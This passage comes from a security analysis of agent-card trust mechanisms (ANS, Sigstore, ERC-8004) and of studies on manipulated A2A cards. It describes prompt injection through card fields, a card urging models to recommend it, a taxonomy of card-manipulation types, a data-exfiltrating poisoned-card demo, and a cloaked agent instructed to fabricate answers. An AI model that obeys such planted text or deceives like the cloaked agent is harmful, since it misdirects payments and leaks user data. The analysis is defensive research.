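A cautious payment agent could also require the address inside the card to be on the registered domain, and run the ANS checks again when it connects there. `pay.fraud.example` would then fail. But the intruder could instead leave the address unchanged and add an instruction to the skills field for the client's model to treat every invoice as approved. The connection would still go to the right server, and all three medals would still be available.

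Most agents' publishers don't host a Trust Card, as the design document acknowledges. For these agents, the monitor checks only domain records and the server certificate. If a publisher hosts a Trust Card but sent no metadata, the monitor uses the first version it downloads as the baseline. If an intruder posted a false version before that download, the monitor would treat it as genuine.

A monitor that finds a mismatch can't act on it alone. The authority waits for reports from several monitors, each with evidence, and then repeats the check itself. This prevents a malicious monitor from getting honest agents delisted, but it slows the response. Under the April draft, a confirmed mismatch leads search services to drop the agent. Under the design document, it leads to a public warning and a lower score, while the certificates keep working. Neither response stops a client from using the agent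 if the client already has the agent's address and doesn't check its status in the log.

ANS aims to detect changes to domain records within 24 hours. If an agent receives ten payments an hour, a thief who redirects its `_ans` record could collect 240 payments before the first report.

### The authority as a new issuer

ANS provides much of what agent cards lack compared with certificates. Every log entry has a known signer, the registration authority, which has made a specific claim about who controlled a domain. If `agents.alderpaper.example` appears in the log with a certificate that Alder Paper never requested, the company knows to ask the authority that signed the entry. The `raId` field also identifies which of the authority's servers handled the registration, so after a break-in investigators can list everything that server signed. Only registration authorities can write to the log,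 so outsiders can't fill it with junk entries.

The proposal also shares the familiar weakness of CAs. Courtney and colleagues want a market of many authorities, each with its own log, and client software that installs all their root certificates. One careless authority could then register Alder Paper's domain for a stranger, and Alder Paper would have to watch every authority's log to find out.

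The domain records limit the damage. A client that starts from `agents.alderpaper.example` follows the `_ans-badge` record to the log that Alder Paper chose, so a false entry in another log would mislead only clients that found the agent some other way. The draft also bars authorities from writing the record that holds the server certificate's hash, so that a compromised authority can't forge both a certificate and the record that confirms it.

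The value of this separation depends on how many companies are involved. For domains held at GoDaddy, the company checks control through the customer's account instead of ACME. According to its website, its public CA signs server certificates, and GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* describes the domain records as automated for these customers. GoDaddy also runs the log. An intruder who took over Alder Paper's GoDaddy account could probably obtain everything a client looks for at gold, since the supposedly independent checks would all depend on the same login. The forged registration would still appear in the log.

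Alder Paper still has to find the forged registration in the log. None of the five roles ANS defines is for a domain owner who watches for unexpected entries. Anyone can read the public feed of events, but it can be filtered only by provider and time, not by domain. A forged registration would have another provider's number, so Alder Paper would need to download the whole feed and search it. This is easy with thousands of agents, but with as many entries as certificate transparency has, Alder Paper would need to hire a monitoring service, which somebody would first have to build.

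One rule helps hijackers. If a different account registers a domain that already has an active agent, the authority must revoke the earlier registration, on the assumption that the domain has a new owner. Attackers like those who briefly controlled the `.gh` domains could therefore register their own agent and have the genuine one's registration revoked. Alder Paper would probably notice quickly, because its agent would stop passing checks, but it could get its registration back only after recovering the domain.

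ANS handles withdrawal better than A2A's signatures. Alder Paper can revoke a version with one request, and the authority logs the revocation. GoDaddy's code issues signed statements of an agent's status that expire after an hour, so a client that requires an unexpired one will learn of the revocation within an hour. But Alder Paper can't revoke the registration of `alder-paper.example`. The draft leaves how to arbitrate disputes over names to a future paper on governance.

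### If the authority and the log collude

Courtney and colleagues divide the work among several parties so that if one is dishonest, the others should be able to detect it. The log rejects events without an authority's signature, and the authority cannot delete events from a log that someone else runs. They admit that this protection fails if the authority and the log's operator work together. The same company may run both, as GoDaddy does.

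Their main answer is to publish the log's root hash on an outside ledger. A companion specification, HCS-27, defines how to post each checkpoint to a topic on a public ledger built with Hiero software, which gives it an order and a time that neither the authority nor the log controls. Suppose the log's operator posts these checkpoints:

```text
12:00    1,000 entries    root 5d1e...
13:00    1,001 entries    root a77b...
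```

If the operator later deletes entry 400, the remaining entries no longer produce the root posted at noon, and anyone who compares the new root with the posted one can prove the log was changed. The operator also can't add an entry on Friday and backdate it to Monday. These protections are especially useful in a dispute about what a company had registered on the day of a payment.

Anchoring does not stop an operator from logging a new false event. If GoDaddy's authority and log registered a stranger as `agents.alderpaper.example` at 12:30, the false event would become entry 1,001, and the ledger would timestamp it at 13:00. The draft describes anchoring as the main protection against an operator that forges events "with no independent check". This claims too much, because anchoring establishes the date of a forgery and preserves the evidence, but Alder Paper still has to read the entry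 and object.

The ledger prevents a split view only if clients also check it. An operator could post one root there and show the payment agent a receipt for another, and none of the three levels includes comparing the two. Witnesses would build that comparison into the checkpoint, but GoDaddy's code signs everything with a single key, and its June list of finished features included neither witnesses nor anchoring.

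The second answer is federation, in which Alder Paper could register with one company's authority while another company ran the log. The authority could then no longer rewrite the log's history by itself. But the log checks only that an authorised authority signed an event, not that the event is true, so a separate log would still accept the false registration. The draft also lists a market of separate authorities and logs as future work.

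### Signing a card in the build pipeline

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, records where a file came from but does not check who controls a domain. The sigstore-a2a project applies Sigstore to agent cards.

Suppose Alder Paper's developers keep the card in a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, where an automated job publishes each new version.

1. The job creates a key pair and asks GitHub for a signed token that names the repository and the job.
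2. Fulcio, Sigstore's CA, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that job. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
3. The job signs the card with the private key.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the card's hash, the signature and the certificate.
5. The job discards the private key and attaches a bundle to the card. The bundle contains the signature, the certificate and the proof from the log.

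Because the certificate is valid for only ten minutes, Alder Paper has no long-term signing key for a thief to steal. The certificate has expired by the time anyone checks it, so the verifier relies on a trusted timestamp to confirm that the signing took place during those ten minutes.

A valid bundle proves that a particular job in a particular repository signed exactly this card, which is good evidence that nobody changed the card afterwards in a registry or on the web server. It doesn't show that the repository belongs to Alder Paper the supplier. A fraudster can open a GitHub account called `alder-paper-invoices` and get a valid bundle for a forged card, so the client has to know the right repository in advance, just as it would otherwise have to know the right key. An intruder who can change the repository's contents can also get genuine signatures.

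Alder Paper can detect that last attack by searching Rekor for certificates that name its repository and comparing them with its own list of releases. As with Sigsum's log, Alder Paper cannot search Rekor for forged cards that mention its name but come from other repositories.

Red Hat's operator, a program that manages agents on a company's servers, checks such bundles when it deploys an agent. It has an enforcement setting, which should make it reject any card that fails. But under this setting it still accepts cards that have no bundle:

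```text
genuine card, valid bundle       accepted
altered card, original bundle    rejected
altered card, bundle deleted     accepted
```

An attacker who can alter the card can usually delete the bundle too, so enforcement mainly catches accidents and careless attackers. A list could record which agents have already published a signed card and must therefore always have a bundle. With that list, companies that have some unsigned agents could switch on the check without leaving their signed agents exposed.

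The operator's check happens at deployment and protects the company that deploys the agent. The payment agent belongs to another company, so it gains nothing from this check unless it receives the bundle and verifies it itself.

### Agents registered on a blockchain

Under ERC-8004, which reached Ethereum's main network in January 2026, an agent's registration is a token with an owner. The token contains the address of a registration file that lists the agent's services. According to GoDaddy's design document, that list can include an ANS name, which lets a client trace the token to a domain that an authority has checked.

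A blockchain deals well with split views because its participants agree on a single history. It also keeps an agent's record after the token is transferred. However, it preserves the file's address, not the file itself. If that is an ordinary web address, the site's owner or an intruder can replace the file without leaving a trace on the chain. An address that contains the file's hash, as in the IPFS storage network, avoids this problem.

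Nobody checks whether a new token in Alder Paper's name belongs to the company. Alder Paper can't cancel a fraudulent token, because only the token's owner controls it. The company can leave a bad rating, but Xiong and colleagues' measurements of fake reviewers suggest that a fraudster could outvote the company for a few dollars. A link to an ANS name helps only if clients check it in both directions. Anyone can write `ans://v1.0.0.agents.alderpaper.example` into a registration file, so the client also needs a record that Alder Paper controls and that points back to the token.

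### Cards that keep some fields private

The Agent-SD-JWT draft's format, which lets one signed card reveal different fields to different readers, would allow a publisher to log a card with private fields. The publisher combines each private field with a random value, called a salt, and hashes the result. It then signs a card that contains these hashes in place of the fields:

```text
private field    salt 8fK2...   "discount"   "12%"
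signed card      SHA-256 of that line: c90e...
```

A customer who receives the field and its salt can recompute the hash and confirm that it belongs to the signed card. Everyone else sees only the hash, `c90e...`. Without the salt, a competitor could hash every discount from 1% to 100% and find the match in a fraction of a second.

Alder Paper could log this signed card without revealing its prices, but the private fields would make false or conflicting claims harder for others to detect. If a thief with Alder Paper's key put a false payment address in a private field, outside monitors would see only an unfamiliar hash among several others. If Alder Paper itself promised two customers different things in private fields, neither customer could discover the difference from the log.

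A publisher can reduce the risk by deciding which fields must stay public. A monitor needs the company's name, its domain and the agent's address to find a forgery, and an honest supplier rarely has a reason to hide them. A log could refuse cards that hide these fields.

| | Agent Name Service | Sigstore for agent cards | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write | Registration authorities, after a domain check | Anyone with an account that Sigstore recognises | Anyone who pays the blockchain's fee |
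| What the record holds | Names, certificate hashes and the card's address; a hash of the description is optional | The card's hash, its signature and the signer's certificate | A token and the address of a registration file |
| Who monitors | Integrity monitors compare live records with the log; domain owners must search for false entries themselves | Owners of repositories, if they search for their own names | Anyone, but nobody has the duty |
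| Whether clients insist | Only at gold, and they may fall back to silver | Red Hat's operator accepts cards without a bundle | Each client decides |
| Who can revoke | The publisher, or the authority after a change of control | Nobody can withdraw a signature; clients must stop accepting the card or its signer | Only the token's owner can change the registration |

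## Measurements and attack experiments on agent cards

A public log of agent cards would have few entries so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains, taken from a March 2026 web index, and collected 310 valid ones, or about one per 116,000 domains.

The true number of cards is probably higher. A search of registered domains can miss a card that exists only on a subdomain, such as `agents.alderpaper.example`, and it cannot reach private catalogues. Many A2A agents may be in such places. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed AI agents, found that six supported A2A, all of them enterprise platforms.

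Cards are more common among companies that already offer services to other software, but still rare. Kin Lane runs APIs.io, a catalogue of such services. In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) describes checking 22,341 web hosts from the catalogue in July. Of these, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers had a card.

### Cards that do not match the standard

Ten of the 65 cards passed all of Lane's structural checks. Another 14 had minor faults, and 41 failed a hard requirement. For example, twelve had a `skills` field that was not a list, and one had no name. Fifteen providers still published their card at `/.well-known/agent.json`, which A2A abandoned in July 2025 and current clients don't check.

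However, Lane's checks seem to mix two versions of the standard. He counts a card as faulty if it has `supportedInterfaces` instead of `additionalInterfaces`, but version 1.0 requires `supportedInterfaces`. He also counts cards with no `url` as faulty, although Ghumare explains that version 1.0 replaced that field. A correct version 1.0 card could therefore fail Lane's checks, and a card in the older format could pass. Some of the faults, such as the malformed skills, are errors in either version. The survey is good evidence that published cards vary a lot, but 41 is not a reliable count of the cards a current client cannot read.

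API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), a follow-up from Lane's company, blames the errors on the fact that publishers get no feedback when their cards are broken. A log could provide it by checking each card on submission. But if the log refused every faulty card, it would exclude many genuine publishers, and strict clients would then reject them too. The log would also have to monitor both addresses. Otherwise an intruder could change the card at the old address, which outdated clients still read, without anyone noticing.

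### How two people labelled the 310 cards

Two annotators independently read all the cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had collected and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They worked from written criteria and did not see the results of any automated check. They agreed on 300 cards. On the other ten, one annotator chose "benign" and the other "suspicious", and they settled these by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

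Agreement on 96.8% of the cards is less impressive than it sounds, because most cards were plainly harmless. Two people who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed on about 83.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

```text
kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)
      = (0.9677 − 0.8351) / (1 − 0.8351)
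      ≈ 0.80
```

That is still strong agreement, but only about the text. The annotators did not check who had published a card, whether anyone had changed it, or whether the agent could do what the card claimed. If a fraudster had copied Alder Paper's card and replaced only the payment agent's endpoint address, the annotators would probably have labelled the copy benign. The 282 benign cards could therefore include forged, altered or false ones.

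The malicious card came from `emc2ai.io` and advertised an agent called Einstein for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a line saying that for certain requests "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A human reader would take this for a boast, but a model choosing between agents might treat it as an instruction. The study did not test whether any model followed it.

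The text of Einstein's card doesn't show whether the site's owner or an intruder wrote that sentence. If the owner wrote it, a log would have recorded the card as authentic. If an intruder added it, the owner could have found an unfamiliar version in the log.

### Ten ways to manipulate a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort manipulated cards into ten types, based on both the cards they found and earlier research into prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

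| Aim | Type | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Get chosen | Indirect injection | Direct orders to the client's model |
| | Ranking manipulation | Boasts, comparisons or unsupported figures |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Text asking a security checker for a favourable verdict |
| Misrepresent the agent | Skill deception | Skills that differ from what the agent really does |
| | Skill chaining | Skills that are harmless alone but harmful in combination |
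| | Out-of-context skills | Skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as a weather agent that trades cryptocurrency |
| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Look-alike letters or unusual encodings |
| | Context pollution | So much irrelevant text that the harmful part is hard to spot |
| | URL pivot | An address that misleads clients about where it leads |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory fields |

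These ten types describe a card's contents, whereas a log shows who published the card and when. Any of them could therefore appear in a log as an unexpected change, if an intruder put it in Alder Paper's card, or as an authentic entry, if a fraudster put it in a card for their own domain.

Alder Paper has no reason to send its customers to a misleading address, so a URL pivot in its card would probably be an intruder's work, and the company would recognise it as an unexpected change. Ranking manipulation and skill deception mostly benefit the publisher by bringing in business, so they are more likely to come from the publisher itself, and a log would usually record them as authentic.

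### Automated checks of a card's text

The same researchers built a checker called SECCARD, which examines a card before the client's model sees it. It first confirms that the card has all eight mandatory fields. It then uses fixed rules to look for signs such as hidden characters, superlatives, suspicious addresses and skills that don't match the description. Finally, a separate language model, the judge, reads the main text fields and labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can only make it return a wrong label.

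The researchers tested nine models as judges on three sets of cards:

- **Real cards.** These were the 310 from the web, with the 28 suspicious or malicious ones counted as untrusted.
- **Derived cards.** The researchers took 60 benign cards from the web and made ten manipulated copies of each, one for every attack type. With the 60 originals, this came to 660.
- **Synthetic cards.** A language model wrote 260 manipulated cards from scratch, some with obvious attacks and some with subtle ones.

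In the table below, "caught" is the share of bad cards that the judge detected (recall), and "false alarms" is the share of benign cards that it flagged.

| Judge | Real: caught | Real: false alarms | Derived: caught | Derived: false alarms | Synthetic: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
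| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

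Scoring was stricter for the derived and synthetic cards, where a judge got no credit for calling a malicious card suspicious. This partly explains why Phi-4 caught every untrusted real card but fewer than half of the synthetic ones. The synthetic set contained no benign cards, so a judge could have scored 100% by calling every card malicious.

False alarms matter most to a company that wants to block cards automatically. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 raised 39 alerts, 25 correct and 14 false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 untrusted cards but also flagged 129 benign ones, so more than four in five of its alerts were false. A payment agent that refused every card Haiku flagged would turn away nearly half of all honest suppliers.

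The headline result of 97.0% caught with 1.7% false alarms needs some caution. The 1.7% is one card out of 60. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 25.9% of the benign real cards but only 5.0% of the 60 used in the derived set, although the researchers describe those 60 as a random sample of the same benign cards. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the higher false-alarm rates from the full set are a safer guide to what a company would see.

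The results for real cards provide little evidence about serious attacks, because 27 of the 28 untrusted cards were only suspicious. The tests also did not include an attacker who keeps rewriting a card until the judge accepts it. SECCARD cuts off the judge's input at 6 kilobytes, which covered over 95% of the real cards in full. An attacker could pad a card and put the harmful text after the cut, where it would not reach the judge but might reach the client's model.

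### What a log adds to a content check

Suppose an intruder changes only the address in Alder Paper's card, to `pay.fraud.example`. A judge sees a well-written card for an invoicing agent. It may notice that the address and the provider's website are on different domains, but A2A allows this and honest companies often use outside hosts. Alder Paper can detect the change without such judgement, because the card's hash is missing from its records.

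With Einstein's card the positions are reversed. The publisher has nothing to report, and only someone who reads the text will object.

| | Text looks harmless | Text looks manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Publisher recognises the card** | No alarm | The content check raises an alarm |
| **Publisher doesn't recognise the card** | The publisher's monitor raises an alarm | Both raise an alarm |

Logs and content checks can also complement each other. A monitor could run the content check only when a new version appears, and compare it with the previous version to find the sentence that changed. If the log keeps the full text, people could also recheck old cards when better judges become available, much as searchers found Fina's earlier mistakes once they had a reason to look. A log that stores only hashes to protect private fields would not allow the comparison or the recheck unless somebody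 else had kept the files.

### Experiments with poisoned cards

A poisoned card carries text or an address meant to make the client's model do something harmful. Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar published a study of such cards in 2026. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the researchers showed in a controlled test that manipulated cards could redirect agents to an attacker's address, and compared ways of detecting the cards.

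A log would help against such a redirection if the attacker had changed Alder Paper's card and clients were strict, but not if the attacker had written the card for a new domain.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a malicious agent's own card contains the instructions. A user asked a host agent, which assigns work to other agents, to book travel. The host's model read the poisoned card and drew up a plan, and the host then sent the user's name, travel details and payment card information to an outside address given in the agent card. Keysight sells a product that simulates this attack, so it has an interest in showing that the danger is real, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work.

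A log would not have stopped this, because the attacker was the publisher. It would have preserved a dated copy of the instructions, which might help investigators find other victims. The same is true of LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle*, a proof of concept in which a dummy agent's card contains instructions for the host to choose that agent for every task and send it the user's sensitive data.

### Spoofed cards in A2ASecBench

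*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests six attacks on a system built from A2A's official sample code, with versions for travel, healthcare and finance. Two of the attacks involve agent cards.

For the spoofing test, a language model wrote a card for an imaginary agent and then produced ten near-copies. Each copy differed in one small way, such as a Cyrillic letter in the name, a higher version number or `.evil.com` added to the address. Another model saw all the cards together and had to pick one. The attack succeeded if that model picked a copy. On average across several models, the attack succeeded in 82.0% of travel tests, 81.6% of healthcare tests and 82.8% of finance tests. On the Agent Network Protocol, a different standard for connecting agents, the rate was 98%.

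These figures look alarming, but a model that chose blindly would also fail most of the time. With k copies and one original, its failure rate would be k / (k + 1). A separate test with fewer copies allows a comparison:

| Copies | Attack success | Blind choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 (main test) | 82–83% | 91% |

The models did about as well as guessing, or slightly better in the main test. This is understandable, since the cards contain almost nothing that could identify the original. For example, nobody can tell from the text alone whether version 1.0.0 or 1.0.1 is genuine. The basic instructions also asked only for a card that could do the job, without mentioning impostors. A second set of instructions told the model to check signatures, but the template for the test cards had no signature field.

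The success rate also overstates how often an attacker would receive the task. Of the nine kinds of change that Li and colleagues describe, only a change to the address would send the client to a different server. A client that picked the card with a Cyrillic letter in its description would still reach the genuine agent.

A log could help considerably because it supplies evidence that the cards lack. If the payment agent has the correct domain, `alderpaper.example`, and the log accepts cards for that domain only from its owner, near-copies listed under that domain would fail a check against the log. A near-copy could still be logged under a look-alike domain, and a Cyrillic letter in the name could hide it from Alder Paper's monitor. SECCARD's rules convert such letters to their ordinary equivalents before checking the text, and a monitor could do the same.

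### Agents that hide what they do

The second card attack in A2ASecBench is capability cloaking, in which an agent's card lists only harmless skills while the agent itself does something else. Li and colleagues put one cloaked agent into each of the three systems and gave the systems ordinary tasks. They counted the attack as successful if the system remained unaware of the cloaked agent, which happened every time. Scores on the ordinary tasks fell sharply:

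| System | Normal score | With a cloaked agent | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.853 | 0.682 | 20% |
| Healthcare | 0.872 | 0.595 | 32% |
| Finance | 0.962 | 0.749 | 22% |

The cloaked agent had instructions to invent its answers, multiply all numbers by at least 100, and add a banner announcing that the data was fabricated. The 100% success rate shows that the sample system had no working defence against a lying agent, even an obvious one, but not how well a system designed to compare agents' answers with their cards would do. Li and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used set of safety filters, but only against the four attacks that don't involve cards.

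A log would not detect cloaking, but its dated copy of the card could help afterwards if the client could also prove which card it had relied on. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) describes a tamper-evident client-side record that distinguishes the cards a client considered, the ones it had been set up to trust, and the one whose address it finally used. With such a record and a log entry, the payment agent's owners could show that Alder Paper's agent did not do what its card promised.

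### Signatures, changes and false alarms

The only known count of signed agent cards covers 18 cards and comes from AgentLair, which sells trust services for agents and so has a stake in the result. Pico's *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F* describes the audit, which was done in May 2026 with AgentLair's own tool. One of the cards was AgentLair's. None of the other 17 publishers had signed its card or published keys for checking signatures, and six declared no way of logging in.

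Even if the 17 had been a random sample, they would not show that signing is almost unknown. Let s be the share of all cards that are signed. The highest value of s that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no signed card among 17 is

```text
(1 − s)^17 = 0.05
s = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 16%
```

The sample wasn't random, since it came from one directory and a web search. The tool may also have looked for the wrong field, because Pico's advice calls the signature field `card_signature`, while A2A calls it `signatures`. Still, the result is consistent with signing being optional and off by default in some software. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had a much larger collection of 310 cards but did not report how many were signed.

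No published figures are known for how often agent cards change. A monitor's workload depends on this number. If all 310 cards changed once a month, an outside monitor that reported every change would raise about ten alerts a day:

```text
310 cards × 12 changes ÷ 365 days ≈ 10 alerts a day
```

Nearly all of these would be false alarms, because most changes would be legitimate. Alder Paper could check its own card far more easily. It would see one change a month, and software could compare the new hash with the company's release records and alert staff only to mismatches.

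Changes are also likely to come in bursts. Version 1.0 of A2A replaced the card's single address with a list and moved the setting for extended cards, so every publisher that upgrades has to edit its card. Pico, in *Every A2A agent card now has a free trust report page*, reports that one directory grew from 4 cards to 50 in 48 hours. An outside monitor that treated every new or changed card as suspicious would be least useful during these bursts, when a forgery would be easiest to miss. Cloudflare had a similar problem with certificate alerts.

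No known study has tested a log of agent cards against forgery. Researchers could adapt A2ASecBench's spoofing test by giving some clients access to a log, letting the attacker submit cards to it, and counting how often each client contacts the wrong server. They would also need to measure how long real publishers take to notice a forged card in the log. This would require publishers who had agreed to take part but did not know when the forgery would appear.
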